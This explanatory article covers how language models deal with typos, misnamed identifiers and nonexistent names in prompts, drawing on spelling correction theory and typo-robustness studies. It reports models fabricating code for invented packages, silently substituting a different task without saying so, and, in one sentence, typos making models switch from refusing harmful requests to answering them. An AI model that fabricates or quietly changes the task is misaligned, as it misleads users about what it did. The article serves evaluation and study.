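# How language models handle typos, misnamed identifiers and mistaken terms in prompts

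## Kinds of naming error and the ways a model can respond

Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People use them to answer questions and write software, and the instructions they type, known as prompts, often contain errors. Some are typos, which are keystroke errors that replace, insert or drop a letter, or swap two neighbouring letters. Others are correctly spelled words that do not fit what the person means, or names of things that do not exist. The difference matters a good deal in programming, where a name must match exactly for the code to work.

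An identifier is the name of a thing in software, such as a file, function, class or package. Identifiers account for about two thirds of the characters in large open source projects, as Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues note in *How Developers Choose Names* (2021). A repository is the collection of files that make up a software project. A coding agent is a language model that can search, read, edit and run code over many steps, so it can look in the repository before it acts. A model without such tools has only the prompt to go on. Both kinds of model read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and one dropped letter can change how a name divides into tokens.

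Suppose a repository holds a function, `parse_config`, that reads the project's configuration file and returns the values in it. A user could send any of these requests:

- "Make `parse_confg` return an empty dictionary if the file is missing."
- "Make `load_settings` return an empty dictionary if the file is missing."
- "Make `load_profile` return an empty dictionary if the file is missing."

A user who writes `parse_confg` instead of `parse_config` has made a typo. A user who calls the same function `load_settings` has used a mistaken term. If a user asks about `load_profile` and nobody ever wrote a function that loads profiles, the name is a nonexistent reference and the request rests on a false premise. Almost any programmer would suspect that `parse_confg` is misspelled, but `load_settings` and `load_profile` are both good function names, and a search of the repository finds neither.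 Only someone who reads the code can discover that `load_settings` refers to an existing function under the wrong name and that `load_profile` has no counterpart.

### Slips and mistaken beliefs

Psychologists who study human error distinguish slips from mistakes. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defined a slip as an action that is not the one the person intended, which excludes errors in setting goals or making decisions. In one of the paper's examples, Norman was leading a conference discussion on the representation of knowledge, said "reputation", and then corrected it to "representation". A textbook chapter, *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, similarly defines a slip as a departure from the person's current intention and a mistake as a departure from a suitable route to the goal. The user who typed `parse_confg` made a slip and would recognise it at once on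 rereading the prompt. Rereading would not help the user who typed `load_settings`, because they typed the name they intended and the error lies in what they believe about the repository.

A slip can produce a correctly spelled word, as in Norman's "reputation", and a mistaken belief can produce a misspelling. A person who believes that the word is "recieve" will misspell it even when typing exactly what they intend. *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) separates non-word errors, such as "graffe" for "giraffe", from real-word errors, such as "there" for "three", and cites studies in which real-word errors make up between 25% and 40% of all spelling errors. Code can contain a similar error. A stray keystroke can turn `parse_config` into `parse_configs`, and if the repository contains a function by that name, a search for it will succeed and the edit will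 go to the wrong function.

Philosophers of language draw a related distinction. In *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977), Saul Kripke separated what a name refers to under the conventions of a language from what a speaker uses it to talk about. In his example, two people see Smith in the distance, mistake him for Jones, and say that Jones is raking the leaves. The name refers to Jones, but in some sense the two people have referred to Smith. Kripke defines the speaker's referent as the object that the speaker wishes to talk about and believes the name stands for, a definition that Bianchi (2019) quotes and criticises in *Speaker's reference, semantic reference, and the Gricean project*. By that definition, the user who writes `load_settings` refers to `parse_config`, although `load_settings` stands for nothing in the repository. The user who writes `load_profile` has no speaker's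 referent either, because the function they have in mind does not exist. Bianchi doubts that there are two kinds of reference, arguing that someone who means to email one person and emails another has not in some second sense emailed the first. Leth (2020), in *Speaker's Referent and Semantic Referent in Interpretive Interaction*, holds that hearers only ever care about the speaker's referent. Smit (2018), in *Speaker's reference, semantic reference and public reference*, adds public reference, the object that publicly available cues indicate the speaker has in mind. This is probably the closest match to what a model can recover, because its only evidence of the user's intentions is the prompt and perhaps the repository.

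### Possible responses

A model that receives one of the three requests has several courses open to it.

- Repair: the model works out the intended target and acts on it, with or without telling the user. Here it edits `parse_config`.
- Fabrication: the model answers as though a nonexistent thing existed, for instance by explaining how `load_profile` works and which arguments it takes. Many papers call this hallucination.
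- Silent substitution: the model does a different task from the one requested and does not say so.
- Creating the missing thing: the model writes a new function under the name in the prompt and adds it to the repository.
- Flagging: the model tells the user that a name or premise appears to be wrong.
- Clarification: the model asks what the user meant before it acts, which costs the user some time and may or may not save more.

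Several of these can occur together. A model can edit `parse_config` and mention that it found no `load_settings`, which is repair with flagging. An observer can't always classify a response from the edit alone. Changing `parse_config` without comment is a repair if the user wrote `load_settings` but a silent substitution if they wrote `load_profile`. Creating the missing thing is an odd case because it makes the request satisfiable after the fact. A user who wanted profile loading may be glad of the new function, but one who meant `parse_config` ends up with two functions that read the same file, one of which the rest of the program never calls.

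Researchers classify naming errors in different ways, and their figures depend on the classification. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, tested models on programming requests that nobody could satisfy as worded, many of which contain a planted fictional name, such as the made-up Rust package `serde_ultra`. They distinguish a fabrication from an ordinary bug by asking whether a perfect debugger could fix the code without changing what the code relies on. A wrong boundary in a sorting routine is an ordinary bug because it can be fixed this way, while importing a package nobody published is a fabrication because the import itself has to go.

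Dasu and colleagues divide ungrounded responses into four groups. Confident fabrication is complete code with no caveat. For example, when asked to use the nonexistent package `dotenv-vault-lite`, DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an install command, a usage example, configuration options and a security tip. In hedged compliance, the model warns that the requested item may not exist but writes the code anyway, which still counts as a hallucination. Task substitution means quietly solving another problem or dropping a constraint. Degenerate output is a skeleton, placeholders, repeated text or no answer at all. A response that says `serde_ultra` does not exist and uses the real package `serde` instead counts as a refusal, even though the user gets working code. A response that corrects a misspelled package name counts as correct.

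*Names Can Hurt* (2026) uses the word "refused" more loosely. Its stress test gave a coding model ten invented package names. The model used one of them, `ultrarag`, as given. For `fastyamlparser` it produced `fastyaml`, another invented name. For six others, including `pdfgenius`, it used real packages such as `pdfplumber` instead, and the study records those six as refusals. This substitution would be a repair for a user who had half-remembered `pdfplumber`, but it would change the task for a user who wanted something they had read about `pdfgenius`, and that user might not notice unless the response mentioned the switch. Refusal rates from different studies may therefore measure different behaviour.

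### The noisy-channel account

Work on spelling correction offers an exact way to say which repair is the best guess. The noisy-channel model treats a typo as a correct word that has passed through a channel which distorts it, and looks for the word that most probably went in. Church and Gale (1991), in *Probability scoring for spelling correction*, built an early corrector of this kind at AT&T Bell Laboratories, and researchers at IBM applied the same idea at about the same time. Let *w* be the word the person intended and *x* the word they typed. Bayes' rule gives

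P(*w* | *x*) = P(*x* | *w*) × P(*w*) / P(*x*)

The term P(*x*) is the same for every candidate, since the typed word does not change, so a ranking of candidates needs only

P(*w* | *x*) ∝ P(*x* | *w*) × P(*w*)

P(*w*) is the prior, the probability of the word before the reader saw what the person typed. P(*x* | *w*) is the channel probability, the chance that someone who means *w* will type *x*. *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* applies the same rule to whole sentences, with the sentence a reader or listener perceives in place of the typed word.

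Suppose the repository in the request about `parse_confg` contains both `parse_config` and `parse_configs`. The user has mostly been working with `parse_config`, so it gets a prior of 0.7 and `parse_configs` gets 0.3. The user would have to drop one letter from `parse_config` to type `parse_confg`, or two letters from `parse_configs`. Dropping one letter has a probability of 0.01, and dropping two has a probability of 0.0001. All of these numbers are invented for illustration.

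| Candidate | Prior | Channel probability | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `parse_config` | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 99.6% |
| `parse_configs` | 0.3 | 0.0001 | 0.00003 | 0.4% |

Each share is one product divided by the sum of the two, 0.00703. The result depends mostly on the channel probability, which is 100 times higher for `parse_config`. `parse_configs` would come out ahead only if its prior exceeded 99%.

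Spelling does not always favour one correction so strongly. Jurafsky and Martin discuss the typo "acress", which is one edit away from "actress", "across", "acres" and several other words. With priors based on word frequency alone, "across" is slightly more probable than "actress". But the writer had typed "versatile acress whose", and once the prior takes the neighbouring words into account, the phrase with "actress" is well over a hundred times as probable as the phrase with "across". People seem to want this context too. The human judges whom Church and Gale recruited to evaluate their program were very reluctant to choose a correction using only the information the program had, and much more comfortable when they could see a line or two of surrounding text. In the coding case, a request to make `parse_confg` "go through every file in the folder" would shift the prior towards `parse_configs`,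 though probably not far enough with these numbers.

A corrector must also allow that an odd-looking word may be right. Simple noisy-channel systems tend to overcorrect, replacing rare but valid words, especially names, with more common ones. More careful systems, as Jurafsky and Martin describe them, change a word only when the best candidate scores higher than the typed word by more than a set margin, and some use a further test to decide whether to change it automatically or only mark it for the user. That choice closely resembles a model's choice between repair and flagging. Overcorrection is also a risk in software, where programmers abbreviate freely and a function may really be named `parse_cfg`. A spelling checker detects non-words by looking them up in a dictionary. The closest equivalent for identifiers is the repository's own list of names, which a model working from the prompt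 alone does not have.

### When the spelling gives no help

The name `load_settings` is about ten single-letter edits away from `parse_config`. At a chance of 0.01 per edit, the channel probability is about 10<sup>-20</sup>, so it is extremely unlikely that someone typed one while trying to type the other. If no name in the repository looks like `load_settings`, the formula has nothing useful to rank. If the repository also contains `load_strings`, a function that reads translated text for the user interface, the formula favors the wrong function. That name is only two edits away, with a channel probability of 0.0001, so a ranking by spelling gives it practically all of the probability, and the model would then edit the translation code.

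Bayes' rule still applies when a user misnames something because of a mistaken belief, but the channel model has to change. Church and Gale explicitly assume that the typist knows which words he or she wants to type and that the noise comes in on the way to the keyboard, which describes a slip. A user with a mistaken belief types exactly the name they intended, so the channel model should give the probability that a person who has a given function in mind would call it `load_settings`.

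Feitelson and colleagues gave programming scenarios to students and professional developers and asked them to name the variables and functions. Across 47 cases, the median probability that two people would pick the same name was only 6.9%. A later repetition, *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (2024), found 6.0%. Yet most people usually understood a name that someone else might have chosen. Feitelson and colleagues suggest that a person first selects the concepts that a name should contain, then picks a word for each concept, then puts the words together. `load_settings` and `parse_config` express the same two concepts in different words. The choice of words also depended on what people had just read. Participants who read in English about credit-card "benefits" nearly all put "benefit" in their names, while those who read the description in Hebrew also used "treat",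 "gift" and "bonus". A user who has just read documentation that uses the word "settings" could easily ask for `load_settings` without being careless.

The same formula works when the channel models word choice instead of keystrokes. Suppose 2% of developers who mean `parse_config`, which reads the configuration file, would call it `load_settings`, and 0.02% of those who mean `load_strings`, which reads translations, would do the same. With equal priors, `parse_config` gets 99% and `load_strings` 1%. It doesn't matter that both chances are small, because only their ratio affects the result. Estimating that ratio requires knowing what the two functions do, which a coding agent can find out by reading the functions, the code that calls them, or the documentation.

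What a prompt probably means also depends on who wrote it. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, restate the noisy channel in terms of the message a speaker wants to convey, and let both the prior and the channel depend on the speaker, including what such a person tends to mean, how reliably their words match their meaning, and how much they know. In one experiment they review, listeners heard sentences such as "the mother gave the candle the daughter" and were more willing to supply the missing "to" when the speaker had a foreign accent. In another, readers who had seen a source swap words were more likely to undo a swap in a later sentence from it, so they had apparently learned what kind of error to expect as well as how often. By the same reasoning, a newcomer to the project who writes `load_settings` has probably misremembered a name, while the developer who wrote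 `parse_config` last week may well be asking for something new.

No choice of channel solves the problem that `load_profile` raises. Church and Gale divide each candidate's score by the sum of all candidates' scores, as in the table above, so the shares add up to 100% however badly every candidate fits. A ranking of existing functions will therefore always produce a winner, even when the user names a function that nobody wrote. As a crude safeguard, their program printed question marks instead of a correction when it found no word within one edit of the typo, as with "notcampaigning". A model working in a repository could similarly reserve some probability for the case where the user means something that isn't there. When that probability is high, flagging and clarification are better responses, as is creating the function if the user plainly wants it.

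The formula gives the best guess for a stated prior and channel, so it is a standard for judging a model's responses, not an account of how the model works. A model that agrees with it may have reached the answer in a quite different way. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, Emura and Sugawara (2026) gave seven models sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender", with arithmetic problems placed between the words, and asked who did what. Three older OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, leaned further towards the plausible reading when they also had to solve the arithmetic. The other four tended to do so whenever the arithmetic was present, whether or not they had to solve it. The experiment measured only answers, and Emura and Sugawara leave the mechanism open. According to *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel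 Inference*, researchers also still disagree about whether human readers misinterpret such sentences or understand them correctly and then make a mistake when answering the question.

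## Experiments that add typos to prompts

A misspelled word usually keeps enough of its letters for a reader to work out what the writer meant. Researchers test how well language models do this by misspelling words in questions with known answers and checking whether the models still answer correctly. Nearly all of these experiments record only a score, so a model that corrects a typo without comment gets the same mark as one that points it out, if both reach the right answer.

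### How the experiments work

The researcher first runs the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, to get a clean score. A program then inserts typos into the questions at a chosen rate, and the researcher runs the model on them again. The typo rate is the number of typos divided by the number of words, so a rate of 10% puts about five typos into a 50-word question.

It also matters where the typos go. A benchmark prompt usually contains a question, an instruction, such as a request to give only the letter of the correct answer, and sometimes a few solved examples. Typos in the question make the material harder to read, while typos in the instruction make it harder to tell what the task is. For HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) put typos only in the docstring, the plain-English description at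 the top of a function, so that the surrounding code stayed valid.

Models start from different clean scores, so researchers often report the loss as a fraction of the clean score:

relative drop = (clean score − score with typos) / clean score

The table applies this to approximate averages for Qwen models on two benchmarks, from *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Belebele has multiple-choice questions about short passages, and MGSM has school maths problems in several languages.

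| Benchmark | Typo rate | Clean score | Score with typos | Calculation | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 10% | 50 | 45 | 5 / 50 | 10% |
| MGSM | 70% | 40 | 27 | 13 / 40 | 32.5% |

The measure does not correct for lucky guesses. Belebele offers four answers to each question, so a model that guesses at random will score about 25. A model whose score falls from 50 to 45 has therefore lost a fifth of its margin over random guessing. On MGSM, where the answer is a number, random guesses are almost never right, so the correction would make almost no difference.

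### Adversarial noise

Early work on flawed prompts looked for the worst case. *PromptRobust* (2023) altered the instruction but not the test question, using attacks designed to find changes that would lower the model's score. It covered 4,788 prompts, nine models, 13 datasets and seven attacks. SST-2, a dataset of 872 sentences, required 73,248 tests per model because each sentence was tested with seven attacks on each of 12 prompts.

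*PromptRobust* also introduced the relative drop, under the name Performance Drop Rate. *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023) writes it as one minus the ratio of the attacked score to the clean score, which is equivalent to the formula above. A negative value means the model did better with the altered prompt. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), the reported drops were roughly 20% to 33%.

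Those figures come from models of the GPT-4 and Llama 2 generation, so they are mainly of historical interest. They also measure the effect of misspellings chosen to confuse the model as much as possible. Ordinary typos are accidental, so they should do less damage than an attack that changes the text by the same amount.

### MulTypo and realistic noise

Zhao and colleagues wrote a program, MulTypo, that imitates the errors people make on a physical keyboard. It works through a text as follows.

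1. Multiply the typo rate by the number of words, and round the result to get the number of typos.
2. Pick a word at random, giving each word a weight equal to the square root of its length. Skip one-letter words and any word that contains a number, whether in digits or spelled out.
3. Pick an operation. Replacing a letter, deleting a letter and swapping two neighbours each have a probability of 28.25%, and inserting a letter has 15.25%.
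4. Pick a position. The first letter has a weight of zero, the second 0.1 and the last 0.2, and the weights rise evenly in between.
5. Make the change if the keyboard allows it. A replacement or inserted letter must come from the key directly to the left or right, and a swap must involve letters that a touch typist types with different hands. If the change is impossible or leaves the word as it was, try another operation.
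6. Halve the word's weight, so that the next typo will probably land elsewhere, and go back to step 2 until the text has enough typos or the program runs out of attempts.

At a rate of 40%, the paper's five-word example sentence, "Colorless green ideas smell furiously", gets two typos. The nine-letter words have a weight of 3 and the five-letter words about 2.24, so "colorless" has a 24% chance of getting the first typo and "green" has 18%. If the program picks "green", it never changes the "g", and the chances for the other four letters are about 17%, 22%, 28% and 33%. By these rules, `parse_confg`, with one letter missing near the end of a long name, is a fairly typical typo.

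To check whether MulTypo's typos look human, Zhao and colleagues showed people 15 sentences with those typos and 15 with typos from a simpler program, which made the same four kinds of change without taking the keyboard into account. At least 15 people rated each language. In English, they judged an average of 10.0 of the MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the others. The MulTypo sentences were judged natural significantly more often in all 12 languages except Arabic. The sentences had typo rates of 10%, 40% and 70%, and ratings fell as the rate rose.

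The main experiment used 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Half were base models, which are trained only to continue text, and half were the same models after instruction tuning, which is further training on following requests. The tests covered 12 languages, though not every benchmark exists in all of them.

Typos lowered scores on every type of task, but by very different amounts. On XNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither, the Qwen models' scores hardly changed at a 10% typo rate. Even the OLMo models, which were trained mostly on English text, lost less than 10 points at 70%. Maths scores fell much more, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that typos do the most harm on tasks that require several steps of reasoning.

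Guessing probably accounts for part of that contrast. XNLI has three possible answers, so random guessing scores about 33. In a smaller comparison on four languages, one Gemma model's XNLI score fell from 55.8 at a 10% typo rate to 43.2 at 70%, a loss of more than half its lead over guessing. Its MGSM score fell from 53.8 to 38.8, a loss of 28%. By this measure, typos did more harm on XNLI, which had seemed more robust, than on MGSM.

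Another possible explanation for the losses is that models have memorised some benchmark questions and no longer recognise them once they contain typos. Zhao and colleagues also tested Qwen models on 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, a difficult maths competition. The models are less likely to have seen these problems in training, but typos generally lowered their scores there too.

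Instruction tuning raised scores on clean prompts without making the models more resistant to typos. The tuned Gemma models' scores on MGSM fell from about 48 to 33 with a 40% typo rate, a relative drop of 31%, and tuned models often lost at least as many points as their base versions. Adding up to three solved examples to the prompt also raised the Gemma and Qwen models' scores but barely changed the gap between clean and misspelled questions.

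The averages across languages look worse than someone writing in English should expect. At a 10% typo rate, the Gemma models' average score fell by 11.9% in Russian but rose by 2% in English. The Qwen models lost 17.5% in Bengali and 5.6% in English.

### Whether realistic typos do less harm

Zhao and colleagues compared MulTypo with random typos and with WikiTypos, a collection of real errors taken from Wikipedia's edit history. These are the scores of a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters on MGSM, averaged over the languages tested:

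| Typo rate | Random typos | Wikipedia errors | MulTypo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| 40% | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
| 70% | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |

Random typos hurt performance far more than MulTypo's did. In a separate test with a Qwen model, the difference was statistically significant on Belebele and MGSM at every typo rate, though not on XNLI. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models handle realistic typos better because similar ones appear in their training text.

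The Wikipedia errors complicate this explanation because people really made them, yet at a 70% rate they hurt the model almost as much as random typos did. The paper describes MulTypo's effect as generally between the other two, but across all five tasks MulTypo did the least damage in 12 of 15 comparisons. WikiTypos also contains words that an editor replaced with a different word, and familiarity with typos would not help a model undo those changes. MulTypo doesn't alter first letters or numbers, which makes its misspellings easier to read regardless of what the model has seen before. The comparison supports the claim that keyboard-like typos are milder than random ones, but MulTypo's simulated typos may well be milder than real human errors too.

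MulTypo added typos only to the benchmark questions and left the instruction unchanged. Its results therefore show how well a model handles misspelled questions when the instruction is spelled correctly. The experiments didn't test whether a typo in the instruction could make a model misread the request.

Maths results depend heavily on whether typos change the numbers. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took problems from GSM8K, a set of English school maths problems, that four open models had solved in their clean form. They then swapped neighbouring characters in 10% of the words, including numbers. The models got 77% of the problems wrong when a swap hit a number, compared with 33% when it did not. A swap that turns 48 into 84 leaves a valid number, so neither a person nor a spelling checker could tell that anything was wrong. Some of the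 lost accuracy in such experiments is therefore due to information missing from the prompt rather than a failure to repair typos.

In another test, Zhu and colleagues put typos in either the part of a maths problem that the answer depended on or an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Typos in the relevant part lowered the score by 21 points, while those in the irrelevant sentence lowered it by 2.5. An average over randomly placed typos combines many harmless ones with a few that lower the score substantially.

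The study also tested correcting the prompts before the model answered. A spelling checker recovered some of the loss from mistyped keys but made results worse when letters were swapped, because it sometimes chose the wrong dictionary word. When Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the prompts, its accuracy on yes/no questions about a passage fell from 73% to 13%, because the rewriting altered facts in the passage. Spelling researchers have long warned about such overcorrection, which can replace an obvious misspelling with a wrong word that is harder to notice.

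### Typos in the instruction

Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *How Important is ‘Perfect’ English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, added errors to the instructions in four prompts from systems in a 2024 translation competition, but left the names of the two languages and the text to translate unchanged. Six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, then translated 500 passages in each of three language pairs.

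The study simulated seven kinds of flawed English. Some prompts contained natural spelling errors, such as doubled consonants and confused vowels, and others had words spelled as a foreign speaker might hear them ("Translejt de follouing lajn"). The remaining kinds were simplified phrasing, very informal phrasing, two combinations of such phrasing with misspellings, and random letter changes.

For each kind of flaw, Schmidtová and colleagues calculated the correlation between translation quality and the flawed prompt's similarity to the original. A correlation near 1 means that quality fell steadily as the prompt became less like the original, and one near 0 means that the flaws made no consistent difference. The correlation does not measure how large the loss was. The averages were 0.77 for random letter changes, 0.49 for natural spelling errors and 0.18 for simplified phrasing. Here too,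 realistic misspellings were less harmful than random ones, and clumsy but correctly spelled English did little harm.

The results varied widely between prompts. With one short prompt, the correlation for natural spelling errors was −0.01, so the errors had no consistent effect. The choice among the four prompts affected quality more than most realistic errors did, and no prompt was best for every model.

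The researchers read the translations and found that most had changed little. Scores fell mainly because the models added unrequested text, such as a friendly introduction, the name of the language or a copy of the source sentence. The models also answered in the wrong language more often. The typos had interfered more with following the instruction than with translating. GPT-4o-mini was an exception. It added less text, and its lower scores usually did reflect worse translations.

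When prompts were so garbled that a person could hardly read them, many responses still contained a valid translation, while some reported an error or asked for clarification. GPT-4o-mini noted that the message seemed to contain typos and then gave the translation. A Llama model treated the instruction as a coded message and made up a decoded version, "Fantastical life line gone".

The models could do this because they could infer the task from the rest of the prompt. Two language names and a sentence in one of the languages are enough to suggest a translation, and a minimal prompt containing only these produced reasonable results. Many requests lack such clues. If "delete" in "delete the old tests" becomes unreadable, the remaining words fit several other tasks equally well.

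### When typos raise the score

A change in score can also come from how experimenters mark the answers. The blog post *Adding Typos Made Haiku’s Accuracy Go Up* describes a test of Anthropic's Claude models on BigCodeBench, a benchmark of Python programming tasks. As the typo rate rose to 16%, accuracy fell by 9% for Opus, the larger model, and rose by 22% for Haiku, the smaller one.

Haiku's answers got shorter as typos increased. The original question was whether harder text would make Haiku work harder, as difficult fonts seem to do for students. The shortening appeared in two versions of Haiku but in none of the small models from other developers, and it did not appear on two other benchmarks.

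Haiku's accuracy rose with the typo rate because of the grading program. Haiku often wrote several blocks of code in one answer, and the program graded only the last. With more typos in the prompt, Haiku switched to a single block in about 20% of cases, so the program found the right code more often. When every block was checked, accuracy no longer rose with the typo rate. Changing only the grading program raised Haiku's score from 31% to 53%, a larger difference than the effect of typos reported in most typo experiments.

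The post puts the human typo rate at about 3% and says that models are mostly robust within that range. This rate seems to count characters, not words, because the post's 24-word sample has two misspelled words at 2%, three at 4% and twelve at 16%. A rate of 3% per character would mean that roughly one word in ten is misspelled, which is close to the lowest rate that Zhao and colleagues tested. Their 40% and 70% rates are far above those of ordinary typing.

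Scores also rose in a study of health care texts, *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, Mehta and colleagues, 2026). The study tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older model for medical text. The models sorted misspelled tweets by sentiment and medical abstracts by condition, and two of them also answered questions about patients' notes. Besides adding typos, the researchers removed some words and replaced others with words that sound alike.

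Performance improved in 38 of 270 cases and fell by less than 5% in another 113, so it held up in 56%. In 15 cases it fell by more than half. These totals count many runs several times, because each sorting task contributes four cases, one for each way of measuring accuracy. Using one measure per run leaves 72 runs, 24 of which involved typos. Performance improved in four of those 24, stayed stable in 11 and declined in nine. None of the nine declines exceeded half. Drops that large happened only when the researchers removed words. Unlike a missing word, a misspelled one still carries some information about what the writer meant.

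Joshi and colleagues give an example of how typos can help. An abstract about gallbladder cancer had the label "digestive system disease", but the model classified it as "neoplasm", meaning a tumour. When typos damaged the words "carcinoma" and "cancer", the model chose the expected label. The typos raised the score without improving the model's comprehension, because they hid a relevant fact that pointed to "neoplasm". Many doctors would probably say that both labels fit.

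*Can Typos Cause Harm?* (Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary typos and rephrasing in harmful requests made several open models switch from refusing to answering unsafely, or the reverse.

### Results for larger commercial models

Most of the evidence so far comes from small open models, but two studies from 2026 include companies' flagship models. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each word outside equations had a 50% chance of getting a typo. A check of 2,400 altered questions, covering typos and three other kinds of change, found that 99.8% still contained everything needed to answer them.

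| Model | Clean score | Score with typos | Points lost | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 74.4 | 4.3 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 64.7 | 9.3 | 12.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 74.0 | 7.5 | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 58.9 | 7.5 | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 34.2 | 9.3 | 21.4% |

Claude Opus 4.5 lost the least performance, but GPT-5 lost more than two of the open models did, so the commercial models were not consistently more robust than the open ones. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with very little reasoning, and it might do better in its normal mode.

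The same study found a more severe failure in code. On HumanEval, Qwen3 32B solved 37% of the exercises in their original form and less than 1% after changes to the wording that included typos and split words. The model had copied the damage into its programs. For instance, it wrote `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, which has the right logic but cannot run. This suggests that a model may treat a damaged name as one it has to keep. The changes had apparently reached the code in the prompt as well as the description, so the result does not mean that a typo in an English request will usually end up in the program.

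Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on prompts with one altered character in 10% of the words. With reasoning off, its average score over four benchmarks fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with neighbouring-key typos and to 85.8% with swapped letters. With reasoning set to high, it fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8% and 81.8% respectively. They suggest that a longer chain of reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps. Each average is based on only 400 questions, so chance could account for part of the difference between the two reasoning settings.

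By contrast, Romanou and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss, from 2.79 to 2.38 points, across typos and two other changes to the words. Whether reasoning helps may depend on the model or the benchmark. Neither study shows whether a user who makes typos should turn it on.

The figures are also hard to reconcile. GPT-5.4 without reasoning lost about nine points with typos in a tenth of the words, and GPT-5 lost about nine with typos in up to half of them. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini fell from 82.1% to 74.9% with typos in only 5% of the words, a relative drop of 8.8%, and then to 68.8% with typos in 75%. More than half of the total drop had therefore occurred by the 5% level. The studies used different benchmarks and different programs to make the typos, and not all of them kept typos out of numbers,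 so the drop in one study is of little use for predicting the drop in another.

Zhao and colleagues found that typos caused smaller relative drops in score for larger Gemma and OLMo models, but the Qwen models showed no such trend. At a 10% typo rate, the drop shrank from 9.9% to 3.7% as the Gemma models got larger. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B lost only one point on maths when prompts contained wrong-key typos, but 13 when they contained swapped letters.

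A model that scores well on clean prompts may still lose accuracy when they contain typos. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested how well 41 open models identify what a user wants from a short request. Qwen2 7B had the best clean score but lost nearly nine times as many points to typos as Qwen2.5 7B, which lost 1.3. The study used only one random set of typos, so the exact ratio could change with another set.

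Typos lowered the average scores of every commercial model in these comparisons, as they did for small open models. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite when the typos changed the individual letters that make up Korean syllables. The size of the drop cannot be inferred from small open models, so anyone who needs a figure for a particular model has to test that model on a similar task. For English prompts with an ordinary number of typos, the loss is often a few points, and it is larger when a typo changes something that the model cannot work out from the rest of the prompt. This is often true of names in software, which these benchmarks hardly test because they rarely ask a model to find an existing file or function from a misspelled name.

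## Experiments with the wrong word, correctly spelled

A spelling checker can catch most typos because the letters don't form a word, but it would miss the error in the question "Who designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid?" The question is correctly spelled and makes sense, but the church is in Barcelona. A model can find this kind of error only by comparing the question with what it has learned or can look up.

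Wrong-word experiments are harder to score than typo experiments because researchers have to decide whether a good response answers what the person meant, points out the error, or does both.

### The Moses illusion in people

In 1981 the psychologists Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answered "two", although they knew the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this error the Moses illusion and similar errors semantic illusions.

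*Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002) lists the designs and results of two decades of such experiments. In Erickson and Mattson's first experiment, a computer showed sentences one at a time for five seconds each, including four questions that contained a wrong name. The researchers checked separately whether each participant knew the relevant facts. People missed the wrong name 52% of the time. The rate was 36% when the questions were printed in a booklet, and 26.5% when the booklet instead contained statements to judge true or false.

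The illusion depends on the wrong word resembling the right one, and nobody is fooled when the question names Nixon instead of Moses. *The Moses illusion* describes one explanation as the best supported, which is that people first check loosely whether a question matches what they know, and inspect it closely only if something seems off. Moses passes the loose check because he and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received commands from God involving water.

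Whether people notice a wrong word depends on the rest of the sentence too. Barton and Sanford, whose 1993 experiments are in Büttner's list, asked people where to bury the survivors of an accident. When the accident was a bicycle crash, between 73% and 93% noticed that survivors shouldn't be buried. When it was a plane crash, only 26% to 46% did, presumably because people expect a question about burial after a plane crash.

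### The same questions put to models

In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) gave 50 newly written questions of this type, including the one about the Sagrada Família, to OpenAI models from GPT-1 to the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT. They also tested 455 people, who overlooked the error in 64% of cases and pointed it out in 26%.

The smallest models mostly gave answers that made no sense or showed a lack of knowledge. As models improved, they began to overlook the error, as people do. GPT-3-davinci-003 overlooked it 72% of the time and pointed it out 18% of the time. ChatGPT did far better than people, identifying the error in 74% of questions with GPT-3.5 and 88% with GPT-4.

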